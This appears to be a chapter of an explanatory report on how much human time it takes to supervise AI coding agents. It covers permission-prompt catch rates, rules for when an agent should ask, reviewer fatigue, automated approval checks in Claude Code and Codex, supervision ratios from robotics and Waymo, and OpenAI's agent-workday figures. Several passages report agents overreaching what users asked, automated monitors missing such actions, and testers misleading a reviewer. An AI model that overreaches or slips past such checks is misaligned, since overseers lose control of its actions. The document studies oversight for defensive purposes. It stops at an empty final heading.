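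However, Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. This suggests that the number of alerts and their repetition reduced responses more than months of exposure did. If the same is true of permission prompts, removing repeated prompts would help more than redesigning them to look new. The medical figures also have the same weakness as approval rates, in that they include many justified dismissals, such as when a doctor ignores a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years.

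None of these studies involved coding agents, and the tasks differ too much for the percentages to transfer. But the studies do make Anthropic's result less surprising. Its testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones while working on a coding task.

### The cost of each catch

A catch rate can be combined with the time people spend on approvals to give a cost per catch:

minutes per catch = minutes spent on prompts ÷ (number of bad actions × catch rate)

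The engineer answers 1,000 prompts in a five-day week, which takes her 100 minutes at 6 seconds each. If five of the actions are bad and she catches 13.6% of them, she stops an average of 0.68 a week and spends about 147 minutes answering prompts for each one she stops. The number of bad actions is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, she would spend more than 12 hours for each one she stopped.

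| How she reviews 1,000 prompts | Minutes spent | Bad actions caught, out of 5 | Minutes per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds each, 17% catch rate | 100 | 0.85 | 118 |
| 6 seconds each, 13.6% catch rate | 100 | 0.68 | 147 |
| 6 seconds each, 5% catch rate | 100 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 30 seconds each, 80% catch rate | 500 | 4 | 125 |

The last row assumes that she could catch 80% of bad actions by reading each prompt for half a minute, which nobody has shown. If she could, careful reading would take five times as long as quick approval, which catches 13.6%, but it would take less time per catch. It would also let through one bad action a week instead of more than four. She would still spend 400 more minutes a week supervising, as much as she now spends in a full day.

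Mistaken refusals also take time. If she refuses 3% of the 995 harmless actions and spends a minute sorting out each one, that adds 30 minutes, and the time spent per catch rises from 147 minutes to 191. Reviewing prompts then saves time only if the average bad action would take more than 191 minutes to fix, as a deleted customer database would but an overwritten scratch file would not.

In Yan's experiment, people spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions and blocked about four of the seven bad actions, which comes to 34 seconds per catch. They spent slightly longer on each prompt than the engineer does, but less time per catch, mainly because bad actions were so common.

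The same calculation can show whether a person should keep approving commands that an automated check has already passed. In Anthropic's study, people caught six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through. At that rate, the engineer's 100 minutes a week would stop one additional bad action about every 35 weeks, or one per roughly 58 hours of work. Because the estimate comes from only six testers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 160 hours.

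## Deciding when the agent should ask

The engineer has limited time to review actions, so the agent should ask for approval only when a review is worth that time. She spends 20 minutes a day on permission prompts, which is enough to read 40 prompts for 30 seconds each instead of 200 for 6 seconds each. Assume again that she would catch 80% of the bad actions she reviews at the slower pace. If software picked the 40 prompts at random and let the other 160 actions run, she would stop 16% of all bad actions (a fifth of 80%). That is slightly more than the 13.6% she would stop by glancing at all 200, and she would stop many more if the software could pick out the riskier actions.

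### The asking rule

A request for approval is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs:

chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing damage that takes 600 minutes to repair, and answering a prompt takes the engineer 6 seconds, or 0.1 minutes. If she catches 80% of bad actions, the prompt saves 0.48 minutes of repair on average, so the agent should ask. If she catches 13.6%, it saves only 0.08 minutes, which is less than the time she spends answering, so the agent should not ask. At that catch rate, a 0.1% risk would justify a prompt only if the damage took more than about 12 hours to repair.

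The result is sensitive to how long careful reading takes. If she needed 30 seconds to reach the 80% catch rate, the prompt would take 0.5 minutes and save 0.48, so asking would not quite be worthwhile. The rule also leaves out mistaken refusals, which make asking less worthwhile, and any time she saves in her final review because of what she learned from a prompt.

Nobody knows a single action's chance of harm this precisely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent should ask when the action is irreversible or expensive, when it affects other people or outside systems, when the agent is unsure what the user meant, or when it has not taken that kind of action before in the same setting. The first two conditions are about the size of the loss, and the last two are about its probability. By this guidance, the engineer's agent should ask before emailing her customers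 but not before running the tests.

### Questions about what the person wants

The same rule applies to clarification questions, except that the "catch rate" is close to 100%, because the engineer usually knows what she wants. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the download should include canceled invoices. A wrong guess takes 16 minutes to correct. A question takes 3 minutes of her time, 2 to answer and 1 to return to her own work, so the agent should ask if its guess has more than a 19% chance of being wrong (3 ÷ 16). If she is already looking at the agent and has no other work to resume, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If she is deep in difficult code and needs 10 minutes to resume, it rises to 75%.

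The idea that the right threshold depends on what the user is doing goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. This gives two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be more certain before it acts.

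*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to agents built on language models. The agent estimates how much the possible answers to a question would improve its final choice, then subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive net value. This method accounts for the stakes, unlike a rule that has the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. In the paper's experiments, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points and a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1. A question that raised the chance of being right by 5 percentage points would therefore be worth 0.5 points for the diagnosis and 0.05 points in the game. If asking cost 0.1 points, the agent should ask only about the diagnosis.

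Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they chose the penalty for asking a question themselves. A company using the method would have to measure the burden each question puts on people, including the time they need to resume their work.

An agent can also search for the answer itself, for instance in old messages or the project's tests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between searching and asking when several agents share one person. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds 25% of the time. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the second search has a 17% chance of success and the third has 10%. At some point, asking the person is better than searching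 again.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can carry on while the person answers. They also showed that an agent can't work out its place in the queue on its own, because the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The simulation assumes that people always answer correctly and that agents have the correct probability of a search succeeding. Real agents would have to estimate that probability, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

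### Checking a long task before it ends

Mistakes can also compound during a long task. If the agent misreads the invoice format in its first few minutes, everything it builds afterwards may be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied when an agent should pause so that a person can check its work.

They first watched eight people supervise web agents on five tasks each. Participants usually went through the same cycle:

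1. **Confirm:** They compared the final result with what they had asked for.
2. **Diagnose:** If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** They told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that point on.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

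Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a scheduling model. In simplified form, the expected time from one verified step to the end of the task is:

time to confirm + chance of a mistake × (time to diagnose, correct and redo) + expected time for the remaining work

The chance of a mistake grows quickly with the number of steps since the last check. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only 35%. Frequent checks add confirmation time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake. The model works backward from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint for each step. If some steps are much more likely to fail than others, it places more checks around them.

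Forty-eight people from a university community tried the schedule with a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake at the same point in both versions. With intermediate checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the checks made the task 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

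The experiment probably overstates the average saving, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to plan the checks, about a third of runs would have had no mistakes, and in those runs the extra checks would only have taken time.

The saving was also mostly in waiting time. The agent's work made up 78% of the total time, and participants had nothing else to do while it ran. Intermediate checks reduced diagnosis time by 17%, or about 4 seconds per task, but increased the time spent confirming. At least 32 of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have come from the agent having less to redo. That saving matters much less to an engineer who writes her own code while the agent runs than to someone waiting for the result.

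For her, a check halfway through might take 2 minutes, plus 1 minute to get back to her own work. She spends an average of 4 minutes per task on corrections, so the check would have to eliminate three quarters of that time to make up for the 3 minutes it takes. If it also shortened her final review from 6 minutes to 4, it would only have to save 1 minute of corrections.

More accurate agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of being right, and only one, at the end, when the chance was 99%. A longer task could still need intermediate checks, since 200 steps at 99% each would all be right only 13% of the time. The model assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake by itself, but a coding agent can run the tests and fix what fails. The model also counts only time, so it would not add a check before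 an action that can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### When asking more catches less

In the asking rule, the catch rate is a fixed number. If people get worse as prompts accumulate, each prompt has a further cost, because it makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next bad action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with the following formula:

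reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 80% at the 35th and a minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Turan then varied the cutoff to find the share of reviewed actions that let the least danger through:

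| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, more harm got through when the agent asked about every action than when it asked about only some. With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions passed when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw about two thirds of all actions.

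These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. Any curve that falls steeply enough will produce a point beyond which more prompts do harm. The simulated reviewer also starts perfect and never recovers during the session, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, and a real reviewer can take a break. Turan had also labeled an unusually high share of the actions, about two thirds, as blocked or needing approval. The percentages are therefore no guide to real use, and the best share to review would probably be much lower where nearly all actions are harmless.

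With a capacity of 25, the engineer's reliability would reach its minimum during the seventh of her 20 daily tasks, and she would catch an average of 38% of bad actions across the day's 200 prompts. If software instead chose 25 of those prompts for her to read, she would catch every bad action among them, so she would do better with the shorter list if it included more than 38% of the day's bad actions. If her catch rate stayed the same all day, however, leaving bad actions off the list would only reduce the number she caught. It is therefore worth measuring her catch rate at different times of day before shortening the list.

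### Letting software approve

If a person sees only some of an agent's actions, something else has to judge the rest. In Claude Code, auto mode does this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an optional preview. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most permission prompts with automated checks. The agent can read information without review. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. A second AI model judges most other actions by comparing them with what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When the second model blocks an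 action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

The check has two stages with different error rates. The first is quick and cautious, and the second looks more carefully at anything the first one flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's work, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

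| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If these rates applied to the engineer's 200 daily requests, the first stage alone would block about 17 harmless actions a day, and both stages together would block about one. But the two stages together also miss more of the actions they should stop than the first stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it delete the work's history.

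The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed. The rate can also be much higher on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode allowed 81% of unsafe actions in a test built around deliberately ambiguous requests, though they say this isn't comparable with the 17%.

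OpenAI added a similar check to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a closed-off working area, where it needed no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions reached the user. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach in a separate test.

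### Should software replace human approval?

The main argument for software is that it doesn't tire and that the alternative, to judge by Anthropic's testers, is rarely a careful person.

Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts make people less safe because people find ways to avoid them. Some users turn off the restrictions, and others write rules that approve far more than they intended. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. An imperfect check may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one if people are more likely to leave it on.

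Letting software approve routine commands also leaves people more attention for the decisions they are better placed to make. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so an agent might use their time better by asking about the plan and leaving those commands to the automated check.

The case against auto mode is strongest for people who read their approval prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. A person may also know things that aren't in the session's messages, such as that a colleague is using the database the agent wants to reset. And when a widely used automated check misses a type of mistake, that mistake can get through in thousands of projects, whereas different people tend to miss different things.

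Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the agents. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer approved about 99% of requests, but they measured this on requests that users had already approved. The figure shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but not that its approvals were right. They also say that the system does not guarantee security and that their own testers misled it.

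Both companies' checks still leave some decisions to people, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The asking rule gives a rough estimate of when human review is worthwhile. For the action with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, software that catches 83% of such harm leaves a 0.017% chance. If the engineer could catch 80% of what the software missed by reading for half a minute, her review would be worthwhile only for damage that would take more than about 61 hours to repair. Losing the customer database could easily take that long to repair, but a mistake in the invoice download probably would not. If she only glanced at the prompt for 6 seconds and caught 5%, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands auto mode allowed, the threshold would rise to nearly 200 hours.

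## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

To get through 20 tasks in a day, the engineer has to run several agents at once. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers worked out how to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Their basic formula uses only the neglect time and the interaction time.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up:

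attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

The engineer spends 20 minutes on each task, and the agent works alone for 60. One agent therefore takes up 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, of her attention. The rest is free time, which she can spend on her own code or on more agents. If she spends all of it on agents, she can run as many as fit into 100%:

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

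For her, that is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 agents. While one agent works for an hour, she can attend to three others for 20 minutes each, and then the first one needs her again.

Four agents would fill her day and finish 24 tasks in eight hours. If she wanted to keep half the day for her own code, she would have time for only two. She can also add up the attention needed by agents that aren't alike. Two agents that each need 25% of her attention and a third that needs 50% would also fill the day.

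Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. For the engineer, this gives 60 ÷ 20 = 3, the average number of agents working at any moment while she attends to the fourth. This version is useful for estimating interaction time, which is hard to observe when much of it is thinking. If she keeps three agents working on average, with no time to spare, and each works for 60 minutes per task, she must be spending about 20 minutes on each task.

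Fan-out can change without any change in productivity. If a faster agent does the same work in 30 minutes and needs the same 20 minutes of attention, the engineer's fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5. She can still finish 24 tasks a day, because the limit is her own time in both cases. A slower agent would raise her fan-out without letting her finish more tasks.

### How long an agent can be left alone

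Neglect time includes only the time when the agent's work is *acceptable*, so it can be much shorter than the time the agent runs. If the agent misreads the invoice format after 10 minutes, it may keep working for another 50 minutes and produce nothing useful.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call a robot's ability to work without attention its *neglect tolerance*. They measured it by giving people a second task, so that they would neglect the robot some of the time. Someone then has to decide how far performance may fall before the robot needs help. A stricter standard shortens the neglect time, which is how long the robot can be left alone, so one person can supervise fewer robots.

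A software team could do something similar by leaving agents alone for 15, 30 or 60 minutes on comparable tasks and checking how much of the work was usable. If the engineer had to check on an agent after 30 minutes, and each check still took her 20 minutes, her fan-out would be 2.5.

### Adding the time agents spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what happens when she doesn't. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) They distinguished three kinds of waiting:

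- **Interaction:** The drone waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do about it.
- **Queue:** The drone waits while the operator deals with another one.
- **Lost awareness:** The drone needs help, but the operator hasn't noticed.

The first kind is already part of the interaction time. The other two go into the formula as extra terms:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

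If each of the engineer's tasks spends 10 minutes waiting for her, her fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

This is a cautious planning figure, not a hard limit. The formula counts the time an agent spends waiting as if it used up her attention, although she may be helping another agent then. With 10 minutes of waiting, each task takes 90 minutes from start to finish, and four agents would need only 80 of those minutes from her. The caution makes more sense for drones, because a drone that waits too long may fail its mission, while an agent that has finished downloading invoices can wait.

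### Why waiting grows so quickly

Waiting time isn't a fixed number, because it depends on how busy the supervisor is. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The average wait is then:

wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of the person's time spent handling requests. At 50% load, the average wait is as long as one request takes to handle. At 80% it is four times as long, and at 90% nine times. For requests that take 20 minutes, those waits are 20 minutes, 80 minutes and three hours.

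The wait grows so quickly because only spare time can clear a backlog. Suppose a difficult correction puts the engineer 20 minutes behind. At 50% load, half of every hour is free, so she catches up in 40 minutes. At 90% load, she has only six free minutes an hour, so she needs more than three hours to catch up, and something else will probably go wrong in that time.

This model exaggerates the problem for someone with only a few agents, because it assumes that requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. If the engineer runs four agents and is attending to one, at most three can be waiting. A waiting agent also can't finish its work and create another request, so new requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows.

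A version of the model with a fixed number of agents gives more realistic results. The table assumes that she spends all her time supervising, and that each agent works for an average of 60 minutes and then needs an average of 20 minutes of her time. Both times vary randomly.

| Agents | Share of her day spent supervising | Average wait per task | Wait by the simple formula | Tasks finished in 8 hours |
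|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 minutes | 18 minutes | 11 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 minutes | 38 minutes | 16 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 minutes | 77 minutes | 19 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 minutes | 162 minutes | 21 |
| 6 | 95% | 47 minutes | 363 minutes | 23 |

Four agents finish 19 tasks a day instead of the 24 that the basic formula predicts, because the supervisor is sometimes idle and at other times has several agents waiting. Each additional agent also adds less than the one before. The third adds more than four tasks a day, but the sixth adds only one or two and lengthens the wait for every task by about 14 minutes.

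The order in which she handles requests also matters. A permission prompt takes her six seconds to answer, but if it arrives just as she starts a long correction, the agent may sit idle for 15 minutes. Answering short requests first would keep more agents working, though interrupting a correction has drawbacks too.

### What happened when people supervised more vehicles

Published figures for how many robots one person can control vary widely. Some robots need two or three operators each, while some experiments have given a single operator 12 to 16 vehicles. The number depends mostly on how much the vehicles can do by themselves.

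*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports one of the larger experiments, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight toward urgent targets. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to decide which ones to redirect and where. They handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain point to a similar decline among air traffic controllers who manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

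Research on people making urgent decisions about missiles suggests that performance starts to suffer when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. For the engineer, that would be 336 minutes a day, or about 17 tasks. Her current 20 tasks take up 83% of her day. She could supervise three agents without exceeding the threshold, but not four. However, an engineer who can let finished work wait may cope with a higher load.

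Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones with varying amounts of help from the computer. They found that including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even in the most automated version, which acted on its own unless the operator objected, this failure alone cut the predicted number by 36%. The same reduction would lower the number of agents the engineer can supervise from four to between two and three.

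A notification can shorten this kind of wait if the agent detects that it needs help. It doesn't help with faults that the supervisor has to spot herself, and people seem to get worse at spotting them as they monitor more machines, as in the robot-monitoring experiment by Dahiya and colleagues.

### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Driverless taxi companies now use this arrangement on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how their remote staff worked. Waymo replied that its assistants don't watch particular cars. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a request to a qualified assistant who is free. The assistant might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car doesn't have to follow the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, after which the assistant can take another request.

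Other companies divide control between staff and vehicle differently. Tesla's staff also work through a queue of requests, but as a last resort they can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora (2026) says its self-driving trucks are designed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

Calculating a fan-out requires knowing how often the vehicles ask for help. All seven companies refused to disclose that, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo told the senator only that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers.

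Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that as of February 17, 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but many are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, so if cars average 20 miles per hour while they are out, about 1,200 are on the road at once, or 17 per assistant. The 70 assistants don't include most of the people who support the fleet, such as those who clean, repair and charge the cars.

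The ratio also doesn't measure how much help the cars need. The cars drive four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds to answer, assistants who are busy half the time would answer one about every 6 miles, while assistants who are busy a tenth of the time would answer one about every 28 miles. Both are consistent with what Waymo has published.

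The ratio may also have changed since February. Waymo operated in six US cities at that time, and by August it was deploying cars to 15, with the number still rising, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Quick answers can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Like an approval rate, the staffing ratio doesn't measure how many answers were right.

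### When every car asks at once

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, requests for help from Waymo's cars stopped arriving independently. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

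For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, its cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times in the area. Not all of these stops involved traffic lights, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So most requests may have got a prompt answer, but the delays still forced Waymo to suspend the service.

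The city's emergency services also had to wait. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so companies try to reduce requests instead. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which tells all the cars there what they would otherwise ask one by one. It also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. An engineer can likewise limit requests by not starting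 another agent while three are already waiting for her.

Missy Cummings, who ran the drone and missile studies, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

A ratio of 17 or 43 vehicles per person is a poor guide to how many coding agents an engineer can supervise, because the work is very different. A Waymo assistant looks at a scene and answers one question about it, and nobody has to inspect each trip before the passenger can get out. The engineer has to understand what the agent has built, and she spends half of her 20 minutes per task reviewing and correcting it.

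If she counted only the time spent on requests during the run, as robotaxi companies do, she would get a much higher number. Her contacts with the agent take 7 minutes per task, so her fan-out would be 60 ÷ 7 + 1, or more than nine agents. That many agents would finish far more work than she could read.

Robots also tend to fail more visibly. A car that stops in an intersection is easy to notice, but an agent that has mishandled refunds may report that everything works. If she is under pressure to keep up, review is the easiest thing for her to cut. Doing so would raise her fan-out from 4 to 7 with the same agent, while an agent that never needed correcting would raise it only to 4.75. A claim that someone supervises seven agents therefore means little without a catch rate.

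The queueing table also assumes that agents run into trouble independently, but agents built on the same model may well misread an instruction in the same way, and agents that share a test server all stop when it goes down. If four of the engineer's agents finish together, each with a fault that takes 22 minutes to review and correct, the last one waits 66 minutes. A single answer may fix every fault that has the same cause, as with Waymo's blackout marking. But she has to recognize that the four faults are the same, and she may not if she looks at them an hour apart.

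In other ways, coding agents are easier to supervise in large numbers. Finished code can wait, and an idle agent can't block an ambulance the way a stopped vehicle can. The engineer might reasonably run five or six agents and accept the longer waits, as long as none of them can do anything irreversible in the meantime.

The best way to find her limit is to try different numbers of agents on different days, in random order, and count the tasks that someone else later finds to be correct. Suppose she finishes 16 tasks a day with three agents and catches every fault. With five agents she finishes 21, but she is rushed and misses half of the faults. If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, as before, about 18 of the 21 end up working and two or three are still broken, so she gains roughly one broken feature for every extra one that works.

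## Judging whether the burden falls as agents gain autonomy

Suppose the engineer switches to a better agent. It stops once per task instead of twice, which saves her 3 minutes, and only half as many tasks need correcting, which saves another 2. Each task now takes 15 minutes of her time instead of 20. If she still delegates 20 tasks a day, her daily burden falls from 400 minutes to 300. But a better agent also gives her a reason to delegate more, and at 30 tasks a day she spends 450 minutes supervising, 50 more than with the old agent.

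The results change again if the agent also works faster. In the last column of this table, it finishes each task in 30 minutes instead of 60. Every version takes 200 actions per task.

| Her time | Old agent, 20 tasks | Better agent, 20 tasks | Better agent, 30 tasks | Better and faster agent, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 6 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Per task | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
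| Per agent-hour | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Per person-day | 400 minutes | 300 minutes | 450 minutes | 450 minutes |

Time per action is the least useful of the four because, like contacts per action, it falls if the agent works in smaller steps. Time per task shows whether delegating is worthwhile. Time per agent-hour determines the fan-out. She could run five of the better agents but only three of the faster ones, and both groups would produce the same output. Time per person-day is what she notices. In an eight-hour day, the old agent left her 80 minutes for her own code, while the new one leaves her 30 minutes if she gives it 30 tasks.

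Her daily burden is the time per task multiplied by the number of tasks. A 25% cut in time per task therefore lowers the daily total only if the number of tasks she delegates rises by less than a third. With the better agent, she passes her old total at the 27th task each day.

More supervision per day can still be worthwhile. If each task would take her 45 minutes by hand, the old agent saved her 500 minutes a day and the new one saves 900. But if she would never have done the ten extra tasks by hand, most of the additional saving isn't time she gets back, and the benefit depends on whether anybody wanted those features.

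The example also assumes that the remaining stop takes 2 minutes, as before. If Bainbridge was right that automation leaves people with the harder part of the job, the stop may take longer. At 5 minutes, each task would need 18 minutes of her time, and 30 tasks would take nine hours. At 7 minutes, the better agent would save her no time per task.

### OpenAI's count of agent-workdays

Some of the companies that build agents now run them for more hours than their staff work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human workday, which is not the same as three days' worth of research.

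The ratio limits how much human time each agent-hour can get. Researchers who did nothing but supervise could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work (60 ÷ 3.1). When the ratio was below one, they could have watched the whole hour. But the ratio doesn't measure how much of the day researchers spend supervising, which could be anything from none to all of it.

The average also covers people whose use of AI varies widely. The median member of the research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agent running time may be just as uneven. If nine out of ten researchers each ran one agent-workday and the tenth ran 22, the average would be 3.1, about three times what most of them supervised.

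OpenAI also found that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. This count uses each day's peak and includes *subagents*, which are agents started by another agent. A researcher who gives one agent a task counts as running four if that agent starts three subagents, even though she wrote one set of instructions and has one result to read. The trend shows that more work is running in parallel, but it is weak evidence that people are managing more work at once.

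The September report's most direct evidence about supervision is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work.

That share could stay the same while the burden changed a lot. If 50 of 100 successful tasks needed intervention, people might have stepped in 50 times or 500. The share also leaves out failed tasks, which may have taken more of people's time than successful ones, since a researcher might correct an agent several times before giving up.

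To judge success, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions are classified as successes, 30 as failures and 30 as uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain sessions are also likely to be the hardest for people to check, so excluding them may make supervision look easier than it is.

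Some human work did disappear. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This saved time for the colleagues who used to answer questions, but a researcher who now spends ten minutes working through a problem with an agent may not have saved any time herself.

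### How often agents finish without help

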